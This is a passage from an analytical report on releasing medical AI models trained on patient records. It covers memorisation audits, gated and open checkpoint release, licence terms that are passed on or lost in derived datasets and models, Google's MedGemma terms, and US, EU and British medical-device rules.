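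No published audit seems to have measured compliance with PhysioNet's clause 9. The nearest evidence comes from *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research*, which examined 453 articles. Code was shared by 61.7% of those that reused existing data and 36.3% of those that collected their own. But the study did not report separately on PhysioNet's users, and its high rates are hard to reconcile with the 12.2% among prediction models. Applying Sounack and colleagues' method to papers that use MIMIC would be a fairly easy way to audit compliance. PhysioNet should have the expertise to do this, since its own Tom Pollard is a senior author of that review.

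### The case for releasing a checkpoint

Anyone with the code and the data can retrain a model, but the result will be slightly different, and the computing can be expensive. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training a version with one billion parameters takes about 1,280 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A hospital that has the checkpoint can skip the retraining and test the original model on its own patients. If a model was trained on private records, outsiders may be unable to test it without the checkpoint.

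There are two main arguments against releasing a checkpoint. Someone could run an untested model on real patients, and a warning on the download page would not stop them. The checkpoint might also reveal something about the people whose records were used to train it.

### Memorisation and membership inference

A model has memorised a record if it can reproduce details that it could not have inferred from general medical patterns. In practice, memorisation is hard to distinguish from such inference. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a good model should flag tuberculosis as a possibility. But if the model predicts tuberculosis for a 36-year-old who has only high blood pressure and knee pain, because that patient had tuberculosis in the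 training data, it has revealed the patient's diagnosis.

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker already has at least part of the record. Models tend to assign higher probability to records they were trained on, so the attacker checks the probability the model assigns to the record's least likely entries. A successful attack may reveal where the person received care. If the model was trained only on records of patients with HIV, the attack also reveals the diagnosis.

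Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV that continues a patient's history as a sequence of medical codes. In one test, they removed codes directly related to infections, substance abuse or mental illness from the prompt and checked whether the model would still disclose these conditions. Given only basic details such as age, the model scored between 0.55 and 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. Given the first 50 codes of a patient's record, it scored between 0.72 and 0.75.

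Those higher scores don't prove memorisation, because a doctor would also guess better with more information. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore looked at individual cases. One patient had a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model reasonably predicted HIV. For another, a 48-year-old with a history of falls, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. They flagged this second case because they saw no relevant clue in the prompt, although many doctors would consider alcohol when someone keeps falling.

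The membership test covered 10,000 records and found no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and others. The researchers still advise particular care with rare diagnoses, because a single unusual code can identify a patient.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on the records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each record. The label has nothing to do with the patient's health, so the model can recover it only by memorising. They also trained a model without the labels and checked whether it would disclose depression when given just enough of a record to distinguish the patient from everyone else in the training data. The table shows results for each full-size model at the point where it worked best, and for a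 small model that they deliberately overtrained.

| Test | Patients in the training data | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that disclosed a patient's depression | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Recovery of the random label (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| The same, for a model overtrained on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The model was no more likely to disclose depression in patients it had trained on than in other patients. It memorised the random labels slightly, with a score of 0.549. Given one patient with label A and one with label B, it would rank them correctly about 55% of the time, which is almost useless to an attacker. The overtrained model recovered the labels of its training patients almost perfectly, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

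These results are reassuring for models trained on very large sets of medical codes, at least against simple attacks, but less so for a hospital that trains a model for a long time on a few hundred patients, which is closer to the overtrained case. An average can also hide a few patients whose records do leak. The model had only about 50 million parameters and was not trained on free text, where names can remain after de-identification. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite one earlier study of a language model trained on clinical notes, in which basic attempts to extract personal details failed but more advanced attacks seemed possible.

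Developers who want to release a checkpoint can copy the most useful part of this design, the comparison with held-back patients. If the model completes the records of training patients and held-back patients equally well, it is probably using general medical patterns. If it does clearly better on the training patients, that is a reason not to release it openly.

### Open, gated or withheld

Open release makes independent testing easiest. Anyone can load a TorchXRayVision checkpoint with one line of code, but the developers have no control over who uses it or for what.

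Gated release means that people must meet certain conditions before they can download the checkpoint. Azizi and colleagues released their models through PhysioNet to credentialed users who sign an agreement. They also chose models that turn an image into a list of numbers, not a diagnosis, so a user would have to do further training before the model could detect an effusion. Needing to do that training probably does more to prevent casual clinical use than a warning would.

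PhysioNet's access controls also reduce the privacy risk. People who qualify for a model trained on MIMIC can generally get access to the MIMIC records too, so they would learn little new from anything the model has memorised. This argument is slightly weaker for the X-ray models in this release, which were also trained on CheXpert, a dataset with separate terms. Access controls also cannot stop an approved user from passing on the model file.

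Sun and colleagues plan to share their checkpoints only with research groups that hold the same data licences as they do. The training data cover more than three million patients in Taiwan and two million in the United States. Few outside groups are likely to hold licences for both datasets, so in practice almost no one may be able to get the checkpoints.

Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, decided separately for each dataset whether to release the models trained on it. They saw minimal risk in releasing models trained on two sets of synthetic or public clinical data. They withheld every model trained on EHRSHOT, which contains the de-identified records of 6,739 real Stanford patients, because of possible misuse and privacy concerns rather than a measured leak. Other researchers with access to EHRSHOT could train similar models,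 but they cannot test the ones that produced the published results.

Gated release seems the best default for models trained on credentialed records. It would probably have suited the EHRSHOT models too, if Stanford had agreed, since the same people could have received both the data and the checkpoint. Withholding a model makes more sense when it has trained for a long time on a few patients' notes and nobody has tested it for memorisation. Open release is easiest to justify when the training data are public or synthetic.

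### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, makes authors explain many of these choices in a checklist of 16 questions. They answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a short justification. Reviewers see the answers, which also appear with the final paper. Four of the questions matter most here:

| Question | What the guidelines ask for |
|---|---|
| 5. Open access to data and code | Exact commands, the software environment, and how to get the data |
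| 11. Safeguards | For releases with a high risk of misuse, measures such as usage rules, access restrictions or safety filters |
| 12. Licences for existing assets | The original paper, version and named licence of each dataset, program or model |
| 13. New assets | Documentation of training, licence and limitations, and whether people consented to the use of their data |

Authors may answer "No" if they give a good reason. The instructions give the example of authors who could not find a dataset's licence. Sun and colleagues answered "No" to question 5 because they could share their code but not their patients' records, an explanation that is more useful to readers than a vague "Yes".

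Li, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *MedVista3D*, answered "Yes" on safeguards for a model that interprets chest CT scans. They promised to release the checkpoint under a research licence with "prohibitions on clinical deployment without regulatory approval". The condition is sensible, but reviewers had only a promise and no licence text to check. The wording also leaves open whether a company could use the model in patient care after approval, which a plain "research use only" condition would rule out.

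Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 54 medical datasets into a benchmark, *MedHEB*. They answered "Yes" to Question 12, on whether the paper explicitly mentions the licence and terms of use of everything they used, but explained that it "does not enumerate every underlying license or term-of-use" and that these details should accompany the final release. "No" would have been more accurate, and the conference would have allowed it. Listing 54 licences is tedious, but it can reveal that one of them forbids what a team plans to do. Lin and colleagues, who had only three datasets, named the terms of each one.

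The *MedHEB* answer on safeguards is also incomplete. It explains that the release leaves out restricted medical data, so users must get that data from the original owners. But it mentions no safeguard for MedEmb, a model whose release the team also announced. MedEmb was trained on the benchmark's data, which appears to include MIMIC-CXR.

Completing the checklist does not fulfill an author's other obligations. NeurIPS does not require code, and reviewers generally cannot reject a paper just for lacking it. A team that used MIMIC could therefore answer "No" to question 5, give a reason that satisfies the reviewers, and still break clause 9 of its agreement with PhysioNet.

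## Passing restrictions on to derived datasets and trained models

A team that releases a dataset or model built from restricted data has to choose terms for it. The obvious choice is to reuse the source's terms, so that recipients make the same promises. In practice, restrictions are often lost or misstated when they are passed on, and it is not always clear whether they apply to a trained model.

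### How terms get lost

The ISIC archive holds close-up images of skin lesions, which researchers use to train models that detect melanoma. Its best-known datasets come from competitions held between 2016 and 2020. Some are under CC0, which waives the owner's rights, and others are under CC BY-NC. In *Copycats*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) found that by May 2024 other people had uploaded 27 datasets explicitly related to ISIC to Hugging Face and 640 to Kaggle. The official website held 38 gigabytes, while the Kaggle versions took up 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times as much.

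Some of the 640 are altered copies, with cropped images or added outlines of the lesions. The copies don't necessarily breach the licences, because anyone may copy CC0 images, or CC BY-NC images for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. The main problem is that several heavily downloaded versions, with around 13,000 downloads, lacked the original source or a licence, which leaves companies unsure whether they may use the images and researchers unsure whom to cite.

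Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found similar problems with other collections. Kaggle had 350 datasets related to BraTS, a collection of brain tumour scans. Someone had uploaded a set of breast X-rays with the explanation "I'm just uploading here this data as a backup". A dataset called "ACDC lung" contained pictures of hearts. Hugging Face had a version of MIMIC-CXR with no documentation or reference. If it contained the real images, whoever uploaded it probably broke their agreement with PhysioNet.

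The sites' own labels are also unreliable. Kaggle gives each dataset a usability score, but a dataset can score 100% with a source as vague as "uses internet sources". Papers with Code, a website that catalogued datasets, listed the eye-image set DRIVE as CC BY 4.0, but DRIVE's creators told the researchers that they had never specified a licence.

Official releases have problems too. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) audited 249 competitions from 2018 to 2023, which included 458 tasks. They could assess the licence and access conditions for 398 tasks, and found some inconsistency in 80% of those. The table lists the main kinds, and a task can have more than one.

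| Problem | Share of the 398 tasks |
|---|---|
| Users must register to get data under a restrictive licence | 33% |
| A separate data use agreement sits beside the licence | 23% |
| Different sources give different licences for the same data | 20% |
| The licence bans derivatives, with unclear effects on AI training | 18% |
| Nobody can find a licence | 16% |
| One licence contains contradictory conditions | 3% |
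| Someone broke a core licence term, for example by omitting credit | 2% |

The 80% figure overstates the problem. PhysioNet makes people register for MIMIC and has both an agreement and a licence, so MIMIC would presumably count as inconsistent too, although its controls exist for good reasons. A better measure is the 38% of tasks that Reinke and colleagues call "potentially non-compliant", which covers missing, conflicting and broken licences. They make clear that even this is not a legal finding, because they judged public documents and did not have lawyers review each case.

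Conflicts between sources are the easiest of these problems to prevent. Organisers might put one licence on the competition's website and another in the paper, and a user who reads only one could unknowingly break the other. Conference chairs had approved a licence in advance for many of the competitions, but only 40% of those competitions used it.

### Two examples of derived datasets

Wu, Wang and Rus (2025), in *MIMIC-SR-ICD11*, describe a dataset with unusually mixed terms. They took hospital discharge notes from MIMIC-IV and had a language model rewrite them as patients' own accounts of their symptoms, leaving out test results and doctors' opinions. The result is 119,178 short accounts, each with a diagnosis. The paper gives different terms for each part of the release:

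| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Rewritten accounts | CC BY 4.0, but only for non-commercial research |
| Fine-tuned model | PhysioNet's credentialed licence, with downloads only from PhysioNet |
| Code | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |

The terms for the code and the model make sense because the code contains no patient text and the model's terms match PhysioNet's advice to share derived models under the source agreement. Wu and colleagues also rule out copies on public model-sharing sites.

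The terms for the accounts are harder to reconcile. CC BY 4.0 allows commercial use, and the added restriction takes that permission away. Creative Commons does not want owners to present such a combination under its name. The team's intention is clear, because they tell anyone who wants to use the dataset commercially or for clinical decisions to get permission from the data providers first. But a catalogue would probably list only "CC BY 4.0", and a start-up relying on it would think it was free to use the data commercially.

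The accounts also have looser terms than the model, which is odd. Wu and colleagues argue that the accounts are synthetic paraphrases and contain no additional private information. That may be true, but a paraphrase of one patient's note still describes that patient's illness, whereas a model usually retains very little of any individual record. Putting both under PhysioNet's licence would have been simpler and safer. The team may have changed the terms since the paper, so users should check the current release.

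The paper also shows that restrictions can become stricter when paraphrased. Wu and colleagues describe PhysioNet's agreement as allowing only non-commercial research and prohibiting clinical or commercial deployment. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the agreement mentions neither clinical nor commercial use. Anyone who passes on a restriction should quote the original text and keep their own interpretation separate.

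In a longer chain, a dataset or model can be several steps removed from the original terms. CT-RATE is a collection of chest CT scans. Another team used software to outline the organs in those scans, creating RadGenome-Chest CT. In *RadGenome-Anatomy*, Ye, Meng and colleagues (2026) then turned the scans and outlines into flat images that resemble chest X-rays, with about 10.8 million outlines of 210 body structures. The model they trained on this new dataset is three steps removed from the original scans.

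Whether CT-RATE's terms apply at each step may depend on how much of the scans remains. Ye and colleagues make each flat image by adding up the density values along lines through the scan, much as an X-ray beam passes through the body. The image therefore contains a compressed version of the scan, while an outline only marks where those lines cross an organ. A restriction on adapting the scans would apply more clearly to the flat images than to the outlines.

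Suppose the original scans were for non-commercial use only, and the second team put a plain CC BY licence on its outlines. Both licences could be valid if the second covered only the outlines. But a company that saw only the CC BY label might think it could use the scans as well. A third team that made new images from the scans would have to follow the first licence, even if it had downloaded everything from the second team. A company should therefore read CT-RATE's own terms before using any dataset in this chain commercially.

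### Choosing terms for a derived dataset

A team can avoid most of these problems by working out the terms before it builds anything:

1. List every source, including any model used to create labels or text, and save its terms.
2. Check whether each source allows users to share altered versions. If its terms don't mention this, ask the owner.
3. On each point, follow the strictest source. If one allows commercial use and another does not, the combined dataset is non-commercial.
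4. If two sources conflict, leave out the material that causes the conflict.
5. Put the same licence, word for word, in the paper, on the download page and in the files.

The fourth step is sometimes unavoidable. A ShareAlike licence requires people who share an adapted dataset to let everyone else share it too. PhysioNet's agreement forbids users to share the data with anyone else. A team that merges images from both kinds of source cannot publish the result without breaking one of these conditions. It could instead publish the code that merges them, so that each user gets the images from the original owners.

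Releasing only new labels, with the image numbers they refer to, also helps, because users still have to accept the owner's terms to get the images. This approach doesn't work well when the labels themselves reveal something sensitive, such as a long quotation from a patient's record.

### Whether a model is a derivative of its training data

Stanford's agreement for the INSPECT scans, which Huang and colleagues reproduce, forbids users to "modify, reverse engineer, decompile, or create derivative works from" the dataset. Taken literally, this would make the scans nearly useless, because researchers have to rescale or resize them before training, as Huang and colleagues did for their own benchmark. The clause is presumably meant to stop people from publishing altered copies, but it doesn't state that purpose or mention trained models.

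BIMCV is more permissive. In its terms for PadChest, it suggests sharing model weights, so it clearly does not forbid publishing a model. Its ban on relying on generated data in patient care still applies to people who signed the terms. Someone who only downloads the finished model has not signed them, so the model's developers need to repeat the ban in their own terms.

Stanford's team also released the models from its INSPECT benchmark. The paper's appendix puts them under a data use agreement for non-commercial research, but the introduction calls them "available open source". These descriptions conflict, because open-source licences allow commercial use. The appendix is more specific, so it is probably the one to follow. Stanford did not need its own permission to release these models, so the release doesn't show that outsiders may share theirs.

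"Derivative work" is a copyright term for a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation of a novel. Trained models arguably qualify because developers calculate a model's weights directly from the data, and the model could not exist without it. Some models can also reproduce parts of their training data. If a model can output a recognisable copy of a patient's scan, it is hard to argue that it contains nothing from the dataset.

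The opposite argument is that copyright protects how someone expressed something, not the facts or patterns that others learn from it. The average age of the patients also comes directly from the data, but nobody would call it a derivative work. A model that has learned what fluid around the lungs usually looks like seems closer to that average than to a copy of the data. Reinke and colleagues cite legal studies which suggest that training is usually not original enough to create a new protected work. It is also doubtful whether a routine X-ray is creative enough for copyright.

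The second argument seems stronger for a typical model that outputs a diagnosis, and the first for a model that has memorised its training data or generates images. But this may not decide a dispute over INSPECT, because Stanford's agreement is a contract, and a contract can restrict things that copyright law does not. The agreement doesn't define "derivative works", so a court would have to work out what the two sides meant by the term. A team that wants to publish a model trained on INSPECT should therefore ask Stanford first.

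### Terms that mention models outright

Dataset owners could avoid this uncertainty by stating what people may do with a trained model. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues, 2019) proposes standard wording for this, called the Montreal Data License. The paper argues that permission to "use" data is too vague for machine learning, because training a model, publishing it and selling it are different activities. The licence lets an owner grant the right to do each one separately. The table applies the main rights to a chest X-ray dataset.

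| Right | What the user may do |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Train a model to measure how well a method works, then report the result but not reuse the model |
| Research | Build and improve models, but use them only for evaluation and further research |
| Publish | Give those models to others, who may use them only for research or publication |
| Internal use | Use a model's output inside the organisation for any purpose, but not for outsiders' benefit |
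| Output commercialisation | Sell the model's readings of X-rays, but not the model |
| Model commercialisation | Sell the model or build it into a product |

The right to publish expressly allows a team to release a model and limits what people who download it may do. The team therefore doesn't have to decide whether the weights are a derivative work, a question the Stanford and PadChest agreements leave open.

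The categories are less suited to hospitals. If a hospital with the right to internal use runs a model on its own patients' X-rays, the output stays inside the hospital, but the patients who benefit from it are presumably outsiders. The right may therefore not cover the most obvious internal use. Benjamin and colleagues built their main example around share trading, where this is less of a problem. They also let owners add ethical restrictions, including exclusions for health-related uses. The owner of a medical dataset should add a line on patient care in any case, since a hospital can treat patients without selling anything.

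Such a line doesn't have to be complicated. An owner who wanted to allow research but not clinical use could write:

> You may train models on these images and share the models for research. Anyone who receives a model must first accept these terms. Nobody may rely on a model's output in patient care without our written permission.

The Montreal Data License does not seem to be common in medical imaging. In the competitions that Reinke and colleagues audited, organisers mostly chose Creative Commons licences or wrote their own. That is a pity, because even an owner who doesn't want the whole licence could copy its definitions.

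### Google's terms for MedGemma

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), which apply to MedGemma and several other medical models, cover derived models in much more detail than most dataset agreements do. The terms define "Clinical Use" as "any use in diagnosis or treatment of patients" and expressly include such use in research. A prospective trial in which doctors see the model's output therefore counts as clinical use.

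The terms define clinical use but do not ban it. After that definition, the phrase appears only in the definition of "Health Regulatory Authorization", which means whatever approvals or registrations a country requires for research, clinical use or sale. Under the conditions for copying or distributing the models, users "must, when applicable, seek Health Regulatory Authorization" from the relevant authority.

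"When applicable" makes the duty depend on local law, so a hospital has to seek authorisation only if its country requires it for the planned use. The word "seek" is weaker than "obtain", so a hospital might argue that it could start using the model while its application was pending. A separate clause forbids any use that breaks the law, which rules this out wherever the law requires authorisation first.

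Some descriptions make the terms sound stricter than they are. The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* states that using the model's weights for direct diagnosis or treatment requires approval as a medical device. Device law will often require such approval, but Google's terms contain no blanket rule requiring it. The article also reports Google's advice against using the outputs for direct diagnosis or treatment. The model card contains similar advice, which describes what Google considers the unmodified model fit for. A developer who adapts and tests MedGemma, and gets any authorisation the law requires, would not breach the terms just by offering the result for patient care.

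Other restrictions could still rule out some uses. Users may not do anything that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. They must also follow Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which bans the unlicensed practice of medicine and "making automated decisions" in areas that affect people's rights or well-being, and gives healthcare as an example. A tool that drafts a report for a radiologist to correct is probably acceptable. A tool that reorders the X-ray queue by itself is harder to judge, because moving a patient's X-ray down could delay treatment. The ban on automated decisions appears in a list of ways to mislead people, so Google may have meant it only for deceptive uses, but its wording is broader. A company planning such a tool should ask Google and remember that the policy can change later.

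People who share MedGemma or a model derived from it must:

- include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable part of their own terms, and tell recipients about them;
- give recipients a copy of Google's terms;
- mark any files they have changed;
- add a short notice file, unless they only offer the model as an online service.

Distributors may add their own terms if these do not conflict with Google's. Offering a model through an online service counts as distribution, so the conditions apply even if a company keeps the weights on its own computers.

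Google's broad definition of a derived model covers modified versions of the original models, works based on them, and any other model trained to perform similarly by transferring patterns from them. This includes distillation, in which developers train a new model to imitate an existing one, often using the existing model's answers as training data. The answers themselves, which the terms call outputs, are not derived models. The table shows how the definition applies in five cases.

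| Case | Derived model? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital fine-tunes MedGemma and gives it to another hospital | Yes | It must pass on the restrictions |
| A company runs a fine-tuned version as an online service | Yes | The same, but without the notice file |
| A laboratory trains a small model to imitate MedGemma's reports | Yes | It must pass on the restrictions if it shares the model |
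| A researcher publishes 1,000 reports that MedGemma wrote | No | The researcher is responsible for the reports |
| A stranger uses those published reports to train an imitation | Yes, by the definition | Unclear, because the stranger may never have accepted the terms |

Google would find the gap in the fifth case hard to close. If it extended the restrictions to outputs, every draft report in a patient's file might need a legal notice. Excluding outputs is more practical, even though someone can use them to copy the model.

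The definition also depends on the developer's purpose, because it covers a model only if someone transfers patterns to it "in order to cause that model to perform similarly". If a team uses MedGemma only to label X-rays as showing fluid or not, then trains a simple detector on those labels, it is unclear whether the detector performs similarly to a model that can also write reports and answer questions. A cautious team would pass the restrictions on anyway, since doing so takes little effort.

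A model can inherit terms from both its starting model and its training data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including MedGemma, on their MIMIC accounts using LoRA, a method that stores the changes in a small separate file. If the file they release is for the MedGemma version, users need to follow PhysioNet's licence for the data and Google's terms for the original model. These don't appear to conflict, since Google allows stricter terms to be added. In practice, most questions about permitted use would depend on PhysioNet's limit to scientific research.

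Google trained MedGemma partly on MIMIC-CXR, whose users promise to use the data only for scientific research, yet companies may use MedGemma commercially. Google may have arranged separate permission, or it may believe that the restriction does not apply to models trained on the data. MedGemma's terms do not mention the training data's licences, so a company that builds on the model cannot tell from the terms alone whether the owners of the original data would object.

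### What an owner can enforce

Even a clear restriction may be hard to enforce, because a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. For example, a researcher might sign Stanford's agreement, train a model and post it online with no terms, and a clinic might then use the model on patients. Stanford could act against the researcher, but the clinic never agreed to Stanford's terms.

Google tries to solve this by requiring each person who shares a model to bind the next recipient to its terms, and by treating anyone who uses a model as having accepted them. The first method fails as soon as someone shares the model without the terms. The second may fail if the user never saw the terms, because courts often want evidence that a person had notice of a contract before enforcing it against them.

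Copyright would be a better tool than a contract, because it applies even to people who never agreed to anything. But if X-rays have little or no copyright protection, the dataset's owner can't rely on it. Model weights may not qualify either, because a computer calculates them and it is unclear whether they contain enough human creativity. If weights have no copyright, an owner who has no contract with a user may have no legal claim, whatever the licence file contains. Trade secret law is unlikely to help with a file the owner has published.

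An owner also has to find out about a breach. An owner is unlikely to check 640 public Kaggle datasets for missing credits, and a model running on a hospital's private computer is much harder to notice. Google reserves the right to restrict use remotely, which is realistic for an online service but not for a file already downloaded. The Decoder reports that developers have posted hundreds of MedGemma variants on Hugging Face. Checking each page for the required terms would be feasible but tedious, and it would not show how people use the models afterwards.

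The penalties also differ. After a breach, Stanford may demand the return of all copies of the INSPECT dataset, but its agreement does not mention models already trained on it. Google's terms require users to delete both the original models and any derived ones when the agreement ends. Google can end it because of a breach, or because it reasonably concludes that a regulator may treat Google as the manufacturer in connection with the person's use. A hospital that depends on a MedGemma-based tool could therefore lose it without intending any wrongdoing, and should have a plan for replacing it. Users must also cover Google's legal costs if their use results in injury to someone.

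These weaknesses matter most when people are careless or dishonest. A large hospital or an established company will usually have a lawyer read the terms, and the lawyer may well reject a model over a clause that no owner would enforce. Benjamin and colleagues point out that vague terms leave scrupulous developers with less data than those who ignore the rules. Clearer terms would reduce this unfairness but not remove it.

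### Licences that restrict how people use a model

Some developers use licences that allow almost any use except those on a list of harmful uses. The best-known family is OpenRAIL, short for Open Responsible AI Licences. Anyone may use, change and share the model, even commercially, as long as they avoid the listed uses and pass the restrictions on. Google's terms for MedGemma are similar, although they are not an OpenRAIL licence.

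The main argument for these licences is that they restrict the use that worries people. A non-commercial clause stops a company from selling a safe tool but lets a charity run an unsafe one, whereas a restriction on patient care applies to both. The listed restrictions also continue to apply, at least formally, when someone fine-tunes the model. Even if the owner never sues, a written ban gives a hospital's managers a reason to refuse when a colleague wants to try an untested model on patients.

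OpenRAIL licences may be hard to enforce because they depend on the same uncertain mix of copyright and contract. A team that combines three models under such licences also has to obey three lists of restrictions, which may define medical use differently. Many programmers object that these models are not open source, because open-source licences must not exclude particular fields of use.

A fixed ban can also remain in force after the reason for it has gone. The licence for BLOOM, a language model that a large research collaboration released in 2022, forbids using it to provide medical advice or interpret medical results. This was sensible for a general model that nobody had tested in medicine. Other researchers have since used BLOOM to build versions of MedFound, a model meant to help doctors with diagnosis, which Wu and colleagues include in their tests. Studying such a model is probably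 allowed, but a clinic that used it to advise patients would seem to break BLOOM's licence, however well the model had performed in trials.

A conditional restriction on use in patient care works better than a permanent ban. Google's "when applicable" wording is vague, but it lets a developer move from research to patient care by doing the necessary work. An OpenRAIL-style licence for a medical model could similarly ban use in patient care until the user has tested the model locally and obtained any authorisation the law requires.

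Gated access remains the better default for models trained on patient records, and it also gives the owner a contract with everyone who downloads them. Behavioural licences are more useful for models that developers can release openly, where the realistic alternative is a licence that doesn't mention patients.

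## Taking a research model into patient care

A licence that permits clinical use shows only that the model's owner does not object to it. An owner may refuse permission because of privacy or money, whatever the model's quality. Before anyone relies on the model's output to treat a patient, its makers and the hospital must also comply with medical device law. A regulator decides whether a maker may supply a product for a stated purpose. The makers and the hospital should also have evidence that patients will be better off, which can come only from studying patients.

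The licence and the law can disagree in either direction:

| | The law allows the use | The law does not allow it yet |
|---|---|---|
| **The licence allows it** | A hospital buys an authorised X-ray tool and uses it as the maker intended | A company trains a detector on CC BY images and sells it to hospitals without authorisation |
| **The licence forbids it** | A Spanish hospital trains its own tool on PadChest and meets every EU condition for hospital-made devices | A start-up trains a detector on CheXpert and sells it to clinics without authorisation |

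The Spanish hospital must get BIMCV's consent or retrain the tool on other data, because a regulator cannot waive the terms the hospital agreed to with the dataset's owner. The company with the CC BY images has permission to use its data but lacks regulatory approval. The start-up lacks both the dataset owner's permission and regulatory approval.

Even the hospital with the authorised tool may not be helping its patients, as the large English trial of X-ray reordering suggests.

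### When software is a medical device in the United States

US law defines a medical device by its purpose. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the definition, which covers software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" or in treating or preventing disease. A research model can therefore become a device when someone offers it to doctors for reading patients' scans.

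In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, issued new guidance on this exclusion on January 6, 2026. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation about the guidance, lists four criteria. Software escapes device regulation under this exclusion only if it meets all of them:

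1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

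The first criterion rules out chest X-ray models. Software that analyses an image to help diagnose a patient is a device, even if a radiologist checks every result.

Models that use only health records have a better chance. FDA interprets the third criterion as covering a list of options but not a single diagnosis or instruction. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. This is a policy and not a change in the law, so FDA could reverse it without Congress. The presentation pairs examples of software that FDA would leave alone with similar software that it would still regulate:

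| FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and artery problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such a problem within the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis for the radiologist to revise | Analyses the image itself to produce the findings |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation from near-real-time measurements |

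Urgency matters because people tend to rely too much on a computer's suggestion (automation bias), and a doctor with ten minutes to act has little time to examine the reasons behind an alert. FDA therefore treats a sepsis alarm as a device function, even if the software uses only ordinary patient information. Many research models trained on MIMIC predict emergencies in intensive care, and they would probably be devices too if a hospital used them on current patients.

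For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends stating the intended use and users, the required inputs, the data behind the software and the results of clinical validation. ONC will soon stop requiring much of this information from makers of certified health-record software, but developers who want to stay outside device regulation still have a good reason to document it.

### What "research use only" means in US law

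In US device law, "research use only" is a label for laboratory diagnostics. FDA's *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013) covers the reagents, instruments and systems that laboratories use to examine specimens such as blood. A product still in the laboratory research phase carries the words "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." This labeling category doesn't include datasets such as a collection of chest X-rays, so "Research Use Only" in Stanford's dataset agreement is a contract term, and its effect depends on the rest of the contract.

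The label alone does not exempt even a laboratory product from regulation, because FDA also considers how the maker sells it. For example, FDA could conclude that a company intends clinical use and that the label is misleading if the company's sales staff routinely visit clinical laboratories that do no research, or if its engineers help customers validate a test for patients.

This reasoning should also apply to software, because it rests on a general rule about the "objective intent" of whoever is responsible for a device's labelling. A developer who writes "not for medical use" on a download page and then promotes the model to hospitals as a diagnostic aid could not rely on the warning for protection.

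Researchers can test an unauthorised device on patients under the investigational device exemption. The exemption lifts many of the usual requirements if the study follows set conditions, and it forbids labelling the device as safe or effective for the purpose under study. Some diagnostic studies are exempt from most of these conditions. To qualify, the test must, among other things, be non-invasive, put no energy into the body, and not be used for diagnosis unless an established method confirms the result.

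A silent trial on X-rays that doctors have already ordered seems to fit that description, but a trial in which doctors act on the model's output alone does not. The team should ask the hospital's ethics board, and the FDA if necessary, before assuming that a study is exempt.

### Tools that hospitals make for themselves

In the EU, a medical device normally needs a CE mark, which is the maker's declaration that it meets EU rules. One exception covers devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) explains how this exception works. The group represents the EU's member states, but its guidance is not legally binding.

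A hospital that uses this exemption must:

- make and use the device within one legal entity, and not on an industrial scale;
- meet the regulation's relevant safety and performance requirements;
- run a suitable quality management system;
- justify why no equivalent CE-marked device meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance;
- publish a declaration about the device and keep detailed documentation;
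- review experience from clinical use and correct any faults.

The guidance gives the example of software that a hospital develops and its own staff use on site. An app that patients use at home would not qualify. The exemption's conditions also apply when a hospital gives a medical purpose to a product meant only for research. By the same reasoning, a hospital that uses a public checkpoint to read patients' scans takes on most of these duties, even though it did not train the model.

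The condition on equivalent devices will often be the hardest to meet. Companies already sell tools that look for dozens of findings on chest X-rays, so a hospital would need data showing that these tools work poorly for its patients. A children's hospital might have a better case if the makers had tested their products only on adults.

The position in Great Britain is less certain. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices there, acknowledges in *General information on the Health Institution Exemption* (updated January 2026) that the legal exemption covers only laboratory diagnostics. Hospitals have long relied on it for software as well. MHRA tells them to keep treating it as applicable and plans to put this practice into law. Until then, a hospital that builds its own X-ray model depends on MHRA's policy for the exemption.

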